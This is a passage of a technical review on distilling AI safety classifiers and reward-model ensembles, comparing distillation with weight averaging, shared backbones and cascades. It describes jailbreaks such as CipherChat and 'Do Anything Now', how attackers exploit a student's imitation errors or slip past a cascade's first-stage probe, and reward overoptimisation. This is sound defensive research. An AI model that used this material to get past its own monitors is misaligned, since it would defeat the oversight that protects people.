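In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a classifier small enough for a phone, so they distilled Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, into a DeBERTa model with 435 million. The student needed 0.6% of the teacher's computation per token and 12% of its memory, and cost about a quarter as much to run on a rented GPU.

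Lee and colleagues started with WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts and responses. They thought its harmful prompts were so alike that a student trained on them would miss new kinds of request, so they had a small language model write 100,000 more. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful response to each prompt. A third version of each prompt had no response, so that the student would also learn to judge prompts alone. Llama Guard 3 labelled all three versions, with a threshold of 0.5. When the researchers grouped similar prompts, adding the generated ones raised the number of groups from 65 to 332.

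The loss gave equal weight to the teacher's output and the label. Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures for the teacher's output, but hard labels worked best, so they used those throughout. For a generated example, the label is the teacher's verdict, so both halves of the loss train the student toward the same answer. For an original example, the dataset's label can contradict the teacher. The loss is then lowest when the student gives a probability of 0.5, so the student's verdict depends on what it has learned from similar examples.

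The next table compares the finished student with its teacher on four benchmarks. *F1* combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, at one threshold. *AUPRC* summarises the trade-off between those two shares over all thresholds. Both are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Teacher, F1 | Student, F1 | Teacher, AUPRC | Student, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
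| OpenAI Moderation | 80.6 | 72.4 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| ToxicChat | 48.6 | 62.8 | 48.2 | 75.5 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 68.5 | 75.8 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Average | 70.8 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 83.6 |

The student has better averages than its teacher but scores lower on two of the four benchmarks. Its lead in AUPRC comes almost entirely from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, on which the teacher did very badly. For WildGuardMix, the student trained on data from the same source. It also learned from that dataset's labels, which probably explains some of its lead, since the teacher may define harm differently.

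Without the generated prompts, the student averaged 72.7 for F1 and 79.6 for AUPRC, so the prompts mainly improved AUPRC. The student trained without them also appears to be distilled, so the comparison has no single-model baseline. Even with that baseline, the results couldn't show what share of an ensemble's robustness the student keeps, because there was no ensemble.

Accuracy on benchmarks like these is no longer a good measure of a teacher's value. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts, compared with 92.1 for a version five times as large. The benchmarks differ from HarmAug's, so the scores aren't comparable, but they show that small classifiers do well on fixed prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) provides one of the few direct measurements of what distillation adds. Its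 distillation step raised the average F1 of a 4-billion-parameter classifier by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### HarmAug under attack

Lee and colleagues tested the student and teacher on several published *jailbreaks*, attacks meant to get a harmful answer out of a language model despite its safety training. Both models detected most of them but failed on CipherChat, a family of attacks that encode their text, where each model's AUPRC was below 50.

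They then fine-tuned both models on 25 encoded prompts and responses, mixed with ordinary data to preserve the models' existing performance. The student's AUPRC rose above 90 on CipherChat and stayed above 80 on WildGuardMix. The teacher still performed poorly after the same number of training steps, and its training took about twice as long. A small classifier may therefore be easier to update once somebody has noticed an attack. But the experiment used few encoded examples, all in one encoding, so it doesn't show that the student would work on a different encoding.

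The shared failure doesn't prove that the student inherited the weakness from its teacher either. A model of the student's size might have missed encoded text with any teacher. To separate the two explanations, one would need to test the same DeBERTa model trained without a teacher, and again distilled from a teacher that handles encoded text.

Another of their experiments comes closer to the test missing from this research, because they optimised a policy against the student and then checked the result with the teacher. The policy wrote prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a target model, as developers do before a release to find weaknesses. Its reward depended on how harmful a classifier rated the resulting exchanges. After the policy was trained, Llama Guard 3 scored 1,024 of its prompts.

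| Classifier that supplied the reward | Its own score during training | Llama Guard 3's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-R4 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| HateBERT | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| HarmAug student | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not reported | 0.99 |

A policy trained against RoBERTa-R4 or HateBERT, older and smaller classifiers not distilled from Llama Guard 3, learned to write prompts that earned a high reward but that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmless. When the policy was trained against the HarmAug student, which was distilled from Llama Guard 3, the student's and teacher's scores hardly differed. The teacher's score was lower than for a policy trained directly on Llama Guard 3, but the student's score was just as low, so weaker optimisation seems a likelier cause than exploitation of the student's errors.

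This is encouraging evidence that a student's imitation error can stay small under optimisation, but it has three limits. The reward also favoured natural-sounding prompts, which kept the policy from straying very far. The student was evaluated against the teacher, so the teacher's mistakes counted as correct. The policy was rewarded for exchanges that the student scored as harmful, so it could only have exploited false alarms. Someone trying to get past a safety classifier needs the opposite error, harmful text with a low score, which the experiment didn't search for.

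### A recipe for ordinary processors

Cruz Filho and colleagues used this kind of distillation to build classifiers for computers without a graphics processor. Llama Guard 3, again the teacher, labeled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as "safe" or as one of seven categories of harm, and the researchers trained students of very different sizes on those labels. They tested all the models on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from other sources, so a student could not score well merely by agreeing with its teacher.

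The table shows each model's F1, averaged over the seven categories, and the percentage of 600 harmless prompts it wrongly blocked. AILuminate is a standard industry benchmark, and ALERT contains prompts with adversarial phrasing. The last row shows a simple statistical model that counts words and word fragments, trained on the same teacher's labels.

| Model | Parameters | F1, AILuminate | F1, ALERT | Harmless prompts blocked |
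|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 55.6 | 58.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 50.3 | 56.8 | 3.8 |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 50.0 | 61.8 | 10.3 |
| MiniLM student | 22 million | 49.9 | 59.6 | 20.7 |
| Word-counting student | – | 52.9 | 53.3 | 25.2 |

The researchers conclude that the better students match the teacher on adversarial text but don't beat it, because the margins of error overlap. Regardless of category, DistilBERT blocked 77.1% of all the harmful prompts, the teacher 73.6% and the Qwen2.5 student 70.8%. DistilBERT takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor.

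The word-counting model came within three points of the teacher on AILuminate, ahead of every neural student, even though it only counts words. Much of that benchmark must therefore be solvable from vocabulary alone. A student could score well there by learning which words tend to accompany the teacher's verdicts, and an attacker who avoided those words would get past it. The harmless prompts, many of which were chosen because they resemble harmful ones, are a better test for this problem, since the word-counting model blocked a quarter of them.

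Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher a ceiling because its blind spots spread to every student. They found two in the training data. The teacher often missed personal information, and it labeled some prompts safe even though they came from collections of only harmful prompts. The researchers corrected the personal-information labels. For the other prompts, they consulted a smaller version of Llama Guard, then the original dataset's labels, and dropped about 90 that neither resolved. In a trial with one of the smallest students, the corrections made no clear difference to the scores, perhaps because they affected fewer than 2,000 of some 75,000 training examples.

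They could find these errors only because the datasets came with outside information about what was harmful. Without that information, the students would have inherited the teacher's blind spots without anyone noticing. A second teacher with different blind spots might have revealed the problem, but the version of Llama Guard they kept in reserve is closely related to the first teacher and may share its blind spots.

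The attack tests are limited because the ALERT prompts are fixed, and nobody rewrote them after seeing a student's classifications. Cruz Filho and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreak detection as a separate line of research, so "adversarial text" here means hostile phrasing, not an attempt to defeat this particular classifier. They also didn't train a student on the datasets' original labels, so the teacher's contribution is unknown.

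### Distilling the classifier into the assistant

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate classifier. The teacher was an assistant paired with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which replaced unsafe responses with a refusal. The student was the same assistant with a *soft prompt*, 100 learned vectors placed before the user's message. Training adjusted only these vectors, so that the assistant alone would answer or refuse as the pair did.

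The method minimises an approximation of the *total variation distance* between the student and the pair, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. If the distance for a prompt is 0.05 and the pair produces a harmful response 1% of the time, the student does so at most 6% of the time. But training only keeps the distance small on average over the training prompts. For a jailbreak unlike any of them, the distance could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

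Alfarra and colleagues compared the method, which minimises total variation distance, with a version that minimises KL divergence. Both made the assistant about equally safe on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. But on 2,000 harmless prompts, the KL student refused 84.6%, compared with 36.1% for the total-variation student and 35.9% for the assistant with the separate classifier. Tests with harmful prompts alone would not have shown that the KL student was a poor copy.

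Alfarra and colleagues write that the student inherits weaknesses from both the assistant and the classifier. They tested it on HarmBench, on a collection of known jailbreaks, and on the well-known jailbreak "Do Anything Now". Under "Do Anything Now", the share of safe responses rose from 37% without the soft prompt to 77% with it. They give no matching figure for the assistant with its separate classifier, so it is unknown how much of the classifier's protection the student kept under this attack. They also expect that an attacker with full access to the model could defeat the student, but they didn't run such an attack.

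Most of these tests used a larger Llama Guard 3 to classify responses as safe or unsafe, and it may share mistakes with the smaller version used as the teacher. On HarmBench, before any distillation, it classified 71% of the smallest assistant's responses as safe, while Granite Guardian, a classifier from another company, classified 92% as safe. The soft prompt still helped when Granite Guardian was the judge, raising that assistant's figure to 98%.

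A student of this kind is no longer a monitor, because it doesn't produce a score that an operator could log, compare with an ensemble's or hold to a threshold. Unlike a new classifier, an assistant also has existing safety training, which further training can damage. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a serious case of this damage. They trained three assistants on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and tested them on a different set of prompts.

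| Assistant | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The increase for Llama 3 was too small to be statistically significant, but the other two appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. About a third of the teacher's responses were careful discussions of a sensitive topic instead of plain refusals, and these seem to have made the students worse at distinguishing what to refuse. Removing these responses reduced or reversed the damage.

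These students learned to write responses rather than score them, so the result doesn't predict what happens to a distilled classifier. It does caution against assuming that imitating a safer model makes a student safer. The teacher was safer than every student before distillation, and its responses were mostly safe, but imitating them on one set of prompts made two students less safe on another.

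### Classifiers with several teachers

A few developers take training labels from several models. The developers found so far use general-purpose language models rather than safety classifiers, and they combine the models' answers in different ways.

*Aegis2.0* (2025) uses a majority vote of three language models, two from Mistral and one from Google, to label whether each response in a training dataset is safe. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a vote can reduce labelling errors before the student is trained. But these three judges' errors may be far from independent, because the developers picked the combination of models and instructions that agreed best with WildGuard, an existing safety classifier. Selecting judges this way favours those that make the same mistakes as WildGuard.

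*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses several language models to filter training data, keeping an example only if most of them agree on its label. This makes the data cleaner but removes the contested examples, where a combined verdict is most likely to differ from a single teacher's. A student trained on the remaining data therefore has little opportunity to learn what the group adds to a single teacher.

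*SafePred* (2026) combines answers from several teachers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, into one training set of about 1,500 examples for a classifier that predicts the risks of an AI agent's next actions on a computer. When teachers disagree about the same input, training on their combined answers pushes the student towards a mixture of them. This preserves the disagreement, but about 1,500 examples can cover only a small part of what an agent might do.

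Adding teachers doesn't always help. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier that explains its verdicts by marking the words that make a prompt unsafe. When three language models labelled these words for training, and a word counted only if all three had chosen it, the classifier's explanations were much worse than when it was trained on labels from the developers' own method. Requiring a unanimous vote may have discarded many words that only one or two of the models recognised.

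No one appears to have tested any of these four classifiers with an attack that adapts to the finished student, then repeated the attack on its teachers. That comparison would be needed to show that a student had inherited its teachers' combined resistance to attack. Other classifiers with several teachers may exist.

### Attacking a single fixed student

An attacker who wants to get past a safety classifier needs just one harmful input that scores below the threshold. For a distilled student, this happens when

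ensemble's score + imitation error < threshold

If the ensemble scores a harmful prompt at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the prompt gets through when the student's score is more than 0.3 below the ensemble's. An attacker can exploit the student's own errors, including those the ensemble never makes, without knowing anything about the ensemble or defeating any of its members.

Repeated attempts make small differences between student and ensemble matter. Suppose an attacker tries different versions of a harmful request. The ensemble misses 1 version in 10,000, and the student misses the same ones plus another 10 in 10,000 because of imitation error. The two would agree on 99.9% of the versions. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

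1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 9.5% against the ensemble

1 − (1 − 0.0011)^1,000 = 66.7% against the student

An attacker who learns from each verdict would probably do better against both. The operator of an online service can slow this attacker by limiting attempts or watching for repeated near-misses. If the student's weights are public, as the HarmAug student's are, the attacker can test inputs privately for as long as they like. Retraining the student on successful attacks closes some gaps, but the new student also makes imitation errors, which may occur on different inputs.

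Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that in chat models, distillation makes attacks that succeed against the student more likely to succeed against the teacher. Keeping the teacher as a backup to check some of what the student has passed may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

A developer therefore can't multiply the student's and teacher's failure rates to estimate how many attacks will get past both. Suppose the student misses 10% of attacks and the teacher, tested separately, misses 5%. If the failures were independent, 0.5% of attacks would get past both. But if the teacher misses 40% of the attacks that get past the student, 4% get past both, which is hardly better than the teacher alone. The developer needs to measure the teacher's failure rate on attacks that succeeded against the student.

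An ensemble would make a better backup against the student's mistakes in imitating it, but not against mistakes its members share. Keeping Llama Guard 3 as a backup to the HarmAug student would have done little against CipherChat, because both failed on it. To catch such attacks, the backup would have to be a person or a differently trained classifier, and it would need to have had no part in teaching the student.

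## Weight averaging, shared backbones and cascades as alternatives

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the ensemble. A developer can also reduce computation by merging the members' weights into one model, letting the members share most of their layers, or running the whole ensemble on only a small part of the inputs. None of these three alternatives needs a transfer set, but each limits how much the members can differ or how often their differences affect the result.

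### Averaging weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model and then averaged them weight by weight:

merged weight i = (weight i of model 1 + … + weight i of model J) / J

The result is a single model that takes no more memory or computation than one member.

This usually fails for networks trained from scratch. Consider two tiny networks, each with two hidden units:

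network 1 = 1 × max(0, x) − 1 × max(0, −x)

network 2 = −1 × max(0, −x) + 1 × max(0, x)

Two networks can both return x for any input but have their hidden units in opposite order, so that every weight in one is the negative of the matching weight in the other. Averaging their weights gives a network of zeros, which returns 0 for every input, while averaging their outputs still gives x.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model can be merged by averaging their weights, because fine-tuning doesn't move them far apart. Ramé and colleagues merged pairs of reward models in different proportions and found that the merged model's accuracy was always at least the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. They also started every member with the same final layer, which they had trained first while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

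The members still have to differ, or averaging would achieve nothing. In *WARM*, they differed in the order of their training data, in training settings such as the learning rate, and in which stage of an earlier fine-tuning run they started from. Members from different pretraining runs, which gave the best protection in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, can't be merged this way.

### How merged weights differ from averaged scores

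Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified reward model that either uses a feature or ignores it. To use a feature, the model's inner layers must detect it and its final layer must give it weight. If one member in five rewards flattery, averaging the scores leaves one fifth of that member's reward for it. Averaging the weights reduces both the detection of flattery and the final layer's weight on it to a fifth, so one twenty-fifth of the reward remains.

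| Members using the feature | Effect left after averaging scores | Effect left after averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

In this simplified model, merging removes more of the member-specific error than an ordinary ensemble does, but none of the shared error. It also weakens any useful feature that only a few members have learned. A merged model's score therefore differs from the ensemble's mean, as a distilled student's does, but mostly because merging weakens whatever the members don't share.

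Wrong labels are a good test of this because each member tends to memorise them differently. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the preference labels and trained two reward models on the result. The merged model agreed with the swapped labels less often than the averaged scores did. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs, equal or better on held-out pairs, and better on summaries written by other language models. But the gains were small. On the summaries by other models, all the plotted accuracies, including those of the single models, were within about one percentage point of each other.

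The effect looked larger when Ramé and colleagues trained policies to write summaries. They measured quality with a control score from a bigger, separately pretrained reward model. When a single reward model supplied the training reward, the control score rose and then collapsed. Merging more models raised the control score and delayed the collapse, although ten models gave no higher peak than six. Merging two models also worked clearly better than averaging the scores of two. They didn't run larger ensembles because of the computation required, so their results don't show whether six merged models protect as well as six separate ones.

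The best policy trained on a merge of six reward models beat a policy trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of direct comparisons. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training data, so it may have rewarded biases that the reward models had learned from its labels. Ramé and colleagues note that if every member relies on a summary's length, the merged model probably will too. The merged model also returns only one score, so the operator can't see whether the members disagreed.

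### Training experts and merging them

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the differences inside one model. They start with a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies, called *experts*, of some of its layers. One expert processes every token. A small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, so they can specialise during training on preference data. Fu and Xue then merge the eight:

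merged layer = 0.75 × shared expert + 0.25 × weighted average of the other seven

The seven weights start out equal, so each of these experts makes up about 3.6% of the merged layer. A short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs then adjusts the weights. If one expert has learned to reward a trick, it has little influence after merging.

Fu and Xue compared this merged model with a four-member ensemble and with their own version of weight averaging, using PPO and reward models of about 1.1 billion parameters. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the *gold reward*, the score that stands in for true quality. When the router had used four or six experts per token, the merged model generally led to higher gold rewards than either alternative. The gold reward still fell after its peak, but ended well above the level reached with an ordinary reward model.

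| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch, relative to one model |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | About 1 hour | 1.00 |
| Experts before merging | About 1.5 hours | 2.39 |
| Ensemble of four | About 4 hours | 4.04 |
| Experts after merging | About 2 hours | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1 nano then compared the finished policies' responses. The policy trained with the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. So the merged model roughly matched the ensemble in a quarter of the scoring time, but the evidence that it was better is weak.

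The reward models were also poor. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness, the ordinary reward model chose the better response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensemble's mean reached 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. An ensemble of stronger members might be harder for a merged model to match. The 13-billion-parameter model had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their biases.

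Fu and Xue also optimised policies against the unmerged experts, which shows the effect of merging. With four experts per token, the merged version reached high gold rewards sooner and stayed fairly stable. With six, it peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged version's gold reward generally kept rising. Merging may therefore have somewhat reduced resistance to long optimisation in the six-expert case. The results also depended heavily on the shared expert's weight. At 0.1, the gold reward fell late in training while the merged model's own score kept climbing.

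### Sharing a backbone

Ensemble members can instead share one large network, the *backbone*, and differ only in small added parts. In a linear-head ensemble, each member has its own final layer, which turns the backbone's output into a score. In an adapter ensemble, each member also has its own small trainable matrices that modify the backbone's inner layers, usually through *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA).

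Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, count the parameters of each design. With k members, M parameters in the backbone, L in a final layer and A in an adapter, the totals are

separate models: k × (M + L)

linear heads: M + k × L

adapters: M + k × L + k × A

The storage saving is large because M is far bigger than L or A. In an example from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten separate reward models take up about 90 gigabytes. Ten heads on one backbone need about 9.34 gigabytes, hardly more than a single model, and the heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

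The two designs differ more in computation. Linear heads all use the same backbone output, so one run of the backbone gives every member's score. An adapter changes the backbone's internal computation, so each member generally needs its own run. Adapters therefore save memory but little computation per input.

Both designs keep the members' separate scores, so the developer can measure disagreement directly. Their heads learn from the preference labels, whereas Hydra's learned the disagreement from a teacher ensemble. But the heads in these designs may all learn the same thing. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), a study of satellite images, points out that heads on a fixed backbone can give similar answers even when their weights differ, because they receive the same representation, labels and training objective.

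The mathematics of linear heads supports this. With a fixed backbone, the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima, so long training drives all the heads towards the same scores wherever the data determine the answer. The heads keep their random differences only for features that never varied between the two responses in a training pair, such as flattery in the earlier example. Disagreement on those features is useful only if the backbone represents them.

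Developers can help keep ensemble members different by using a separate learning rate for the adapters. *POETS* (2026) does this for ensembles of policies on a shared backbone. With a well-chosen rate, the policies became very different early in training, then gradually converged. That convergence would be a drawback in a reward ensemble, whose members need to stay different.

### Early tests of shared backbones

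Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three linear heads on a shared backbone with three full reward models. They trained the backbone along with the heads, used the lowest of the three scores as the reward, and ran PPO for much longer than usual to provoke overoptimisation. The policy and reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied the gold reward.

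With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads largely prevented the fall and reached gold rewards similar to those of the three full models. This comes close to testing whether the linear-head design keeps an ensemble's robustness, and nobody has published that test for distillation. But all three full models came from the same pretrained model, so they differed little to begin with. The result doesn't show that three heads can replace three differently pretrained models.

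Zhang and colleagues compared linear heads with adapters in three-member ensembles of 7-billion-parameter models. They suspected that sharing the whole backbone would limit the members' diversity. Adapters alone didn't work well, because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. The researchers therefore trained the backbone with linear heads on part of the data and then trained the adapters on the rest.

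Under best-of-n selection with up to 200 responses, the adapter ensemble and the ensemble of separate models selected the best responses, as judged by GPT-4. Under PPO, the separate models didn't fit in memory, and adapters did better than linear heads. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the policy trained with adapters averaged 4.35 out of 10 and the one trained with linear heads 4.20, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. Adapters probably helped a little, but they required several times the computation per score.

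### How the uncertainty estimates compare

*RewardUQ* gives a more recent comparison, with backbones of up to 32 billion parameters. It covers ensembles of small multi-layer heads, ensembles of adapters, a method that randomly switches off parts of a model to produce varied scores, and a single *Bayesian linear head*. The last of these has no members at all. It calculates its uncertainty from the training data:

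uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z is the vector that the backbone produces for a response, z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, the sum runs over all pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The uncertainty is high when a response differs from others in ways that the two responses in a training pair rarely did.

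Suppose one number in z measures flattery, f, and varies independently of the others. Its contribution to the uncertainty is f / √(λ + s), where s is the sum of the squared differences in flattery over the training pairs. With λ = 1 and no flattery in the data, the contribution is f. If s is 99, it falls to f/10. So a single model that takes little compute can warn of unfamiliar flattery, if the backbone represents flattery.

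The main measure in *RewardUQ* rises when a method confidently picks the response people prefer, and falls when it confidently picks the other. A choice counts as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses don't overlap. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

The choice of backbone mattered more. Methods that keep the backbone fixed did much better when it was already a trained reward model. On general-purpose backbones, they did worse than adapters and random switching, which can change how the model represents a response. Improvements shrank as models grew, apparently because larger models were more often confidently wrong.

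The comparison leaves out ensembles of fully separate models, so it can't show how much any of the methods loses by using less compute. It also uses fixed pairs of responses rather than responses a policy found by optimising against the scores.

### Running the ensemble only when needed

A *cascade* keeps the expensive monitor but runs it on few inputs. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes suspicious inputs to a second stage. The average cost per input is

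first stage's cost + share passed on × second stage's cost

If the first stage uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of inputs to an ensemble of five, the cascade uses an average of 0.275 model runs per input. A distilled student as large as one member would need a full run for every input, so a cascade can use less compute than distillation, although the developer still has to store all five members and keep them ready to run.

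Cunningham and colleagues built such a system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that reads the policy's own activations as it writes. The policy computes these anyway, which makes the probe thousands of times cheaper than even a small separate classifier. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

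final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

In tests on about 7,000 earlier attempts to extract dangerous information, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, which takes more computation. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two classifiers, so reading activations seems to have added different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which may slightly overstate the combinations' performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

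The probe is itself a distilled student, trained on the probabilities that a larger classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4, gave to training exchanges. The protection came from pairing two different monitors. Distillation added little, since training the probe on the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

The next table compares the system with its predecessors. "Separate input and output" is the previous generation, with one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The "exchange classifier" reads both together. "Two classifiers" is an earlier cascade with a small classifier as its first stage. A serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

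| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious attack. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

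This is strong evidence that the cheaper system remained hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it was harder to defeat than the earlier cascade. If both were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The systems also protected different versions of Claude.

### Attacks that never reach the ensemble

Below the first threshold, only the probe decides. If the first stage misses a share a of attacks and the second stage misses a share b of those it receives, the cascade misses

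a + (1 − a) × b

If a cascade's first stage is a probe that misses 2% of harmful text, and its second stage is an ensemble that misses 1% of the harmful text it receives, the cascade misses about 3%. Even a perfect ensemble wouldn't catch the 2% that the probe misses, because that text never reaches it. The probe can use a low threshold for flagging text, because a false alarm there only adds some computation and doesn't refuse anyone. But an attacker who can make harmful text look harmless to the probe doesn't need to fool the ensemble.

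*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe allows inputs with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and a prompted language model judges the rest. Pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

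Routing can also undo a guarantee that holds for each monitor separately. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) studies classifiers that can sometimes prove that no small change to an input would alter their answer. The cascade uses the first classifier that can give such a proof. Suppose the first classifier has no proof for a picture, and the second answers "cat" with one. After a small change to the picture, the first may be able to answer "dog" with a proof. Each proof is valid for its own classifier, but the cascade's answer has changed because it now comes from a different classifier.

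A cascade's misses do less harm with reward models than with safety classifiers. In best-of-64 selection, a distilled student could score all 64 responses and the ensemble could rescore the top eight. With five members, this takes 64 + 40 = 104 model runs instead of 320. A response that exploits the student's errors gets a high score, so the ensemble rescores it. The cascade misses good responses that the student underrates, which loses some quality but doesn't reward an exploit. With a safety classifier, a successful attack gets a low score from the student, so the ensemble never checks it.

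### Comparing the methods

None of these experiments includes a student distilled from the same ensemble, so they don't show how distillation compares with the alternatives. If an ensemble's members are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, weight averaging is the simplest choice, and Ramé and colleagues' results suggest that it may improve on averaging the scores. If the members have different pretraining or designs, their weights can't be merged, but a student can still learn from their scores. For a safety classifier that sees mostly harmless traffic, a cascade can run the full ensemble only on inputs that look doubtful.

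The table assumes five members of equal size.

| Method | What the developer stores | Computation per input | Disagreement available | Diversity given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Five models | Five runs | Yes | None |
| Distilled student | One model | One run | Only as a prediction, if the student learned to make one | Whatever the student fails to imitate |
| Averaged weights | One model | One run | No | Different pretraining and designs, and features that few members learned |
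| Shared backbone, linear heads | One model and five small layers | One run | Yes, between heads | Different internal representations |
| Shared backbone, adapters | One model and five adapters | About five runs | Yes, between adapters | Different pretraining and designs |
| Cascade | Five models and a cheap first stage | First stage always, five runs when it passes an input on | Only for inputs passed on | None for inputs passed on, all of it for the rest |

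## How to measure whether robustness was inherited

A direct test would search separately for the errors of the ensemble and of its student, and compare both with models not distilled from an ensemble. Methods for this already exist. Most of the difficulty is in attacking every system equally hard and running enough trials.

### Four systems to compare

| System | How the developer makes it | Alternative explanation it tests |
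|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Combines several members' scores | The ensemble had no extra robustness to pass on |
| Student | Distils the aggregate score into one model | – |
| Single-model baseline | Trains a model of the student's size on the original labels | Any model of this size would have been as robust |
| Larger single model | Trains one model on the labels until it matches the ensemble's accuracy | The ensemble is robust only because it is more accurate |

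The test has to include the ensemble because it may not be more robust than a single model. Maroto and colleagues, for example, couldn't establish whether their ensemble of image classifiers was more robust than one network. The test includes the larger model because Abe and colleagues found that a single wider network can match an ensemble under distribution shift. If the larger model also resists attacks as well as the ensemble does, having several members wasn't essential to robustness, and the developer could distil the larger model instead.

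The baseline should start from the same pretrained weights as the student and get the same amount of tuning. But the student's transfer set may include many unlabelled inputs that the baseline is never trained on, and those inputs alone could make the student more robust. A student distilled from one ensemble member on the same transfer set is therefore a useful fifth system. If it is as robust as the ensemble's student, the gain over the baseline came from distillation or the extra inputs, not from having several teachers.

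### Direct attacks and replayed attacks

An easy way to test a student is to run it on inputs that fooled the ensemble. This shows whether the student has copied the ensemble's mistakes. It isn't designed to find the student's own imitation errors, because whoever built those inputs was looking for errors in the ensemble.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested an image classifier with a component that cleans up each picture first. It classified 75% of pictures correctly when the attacks were built against the same classifier without that component, and 0% when they were built against the complete system.

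They found the same pattern with a detector, which is closer to a safety classifier. It flagged pictures to which a model of ordinary images assigned low probability. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught 99.7% of attacks that were designed without taking it into account. It caught none when the attacks were also designed to make each picture more probable under that model.

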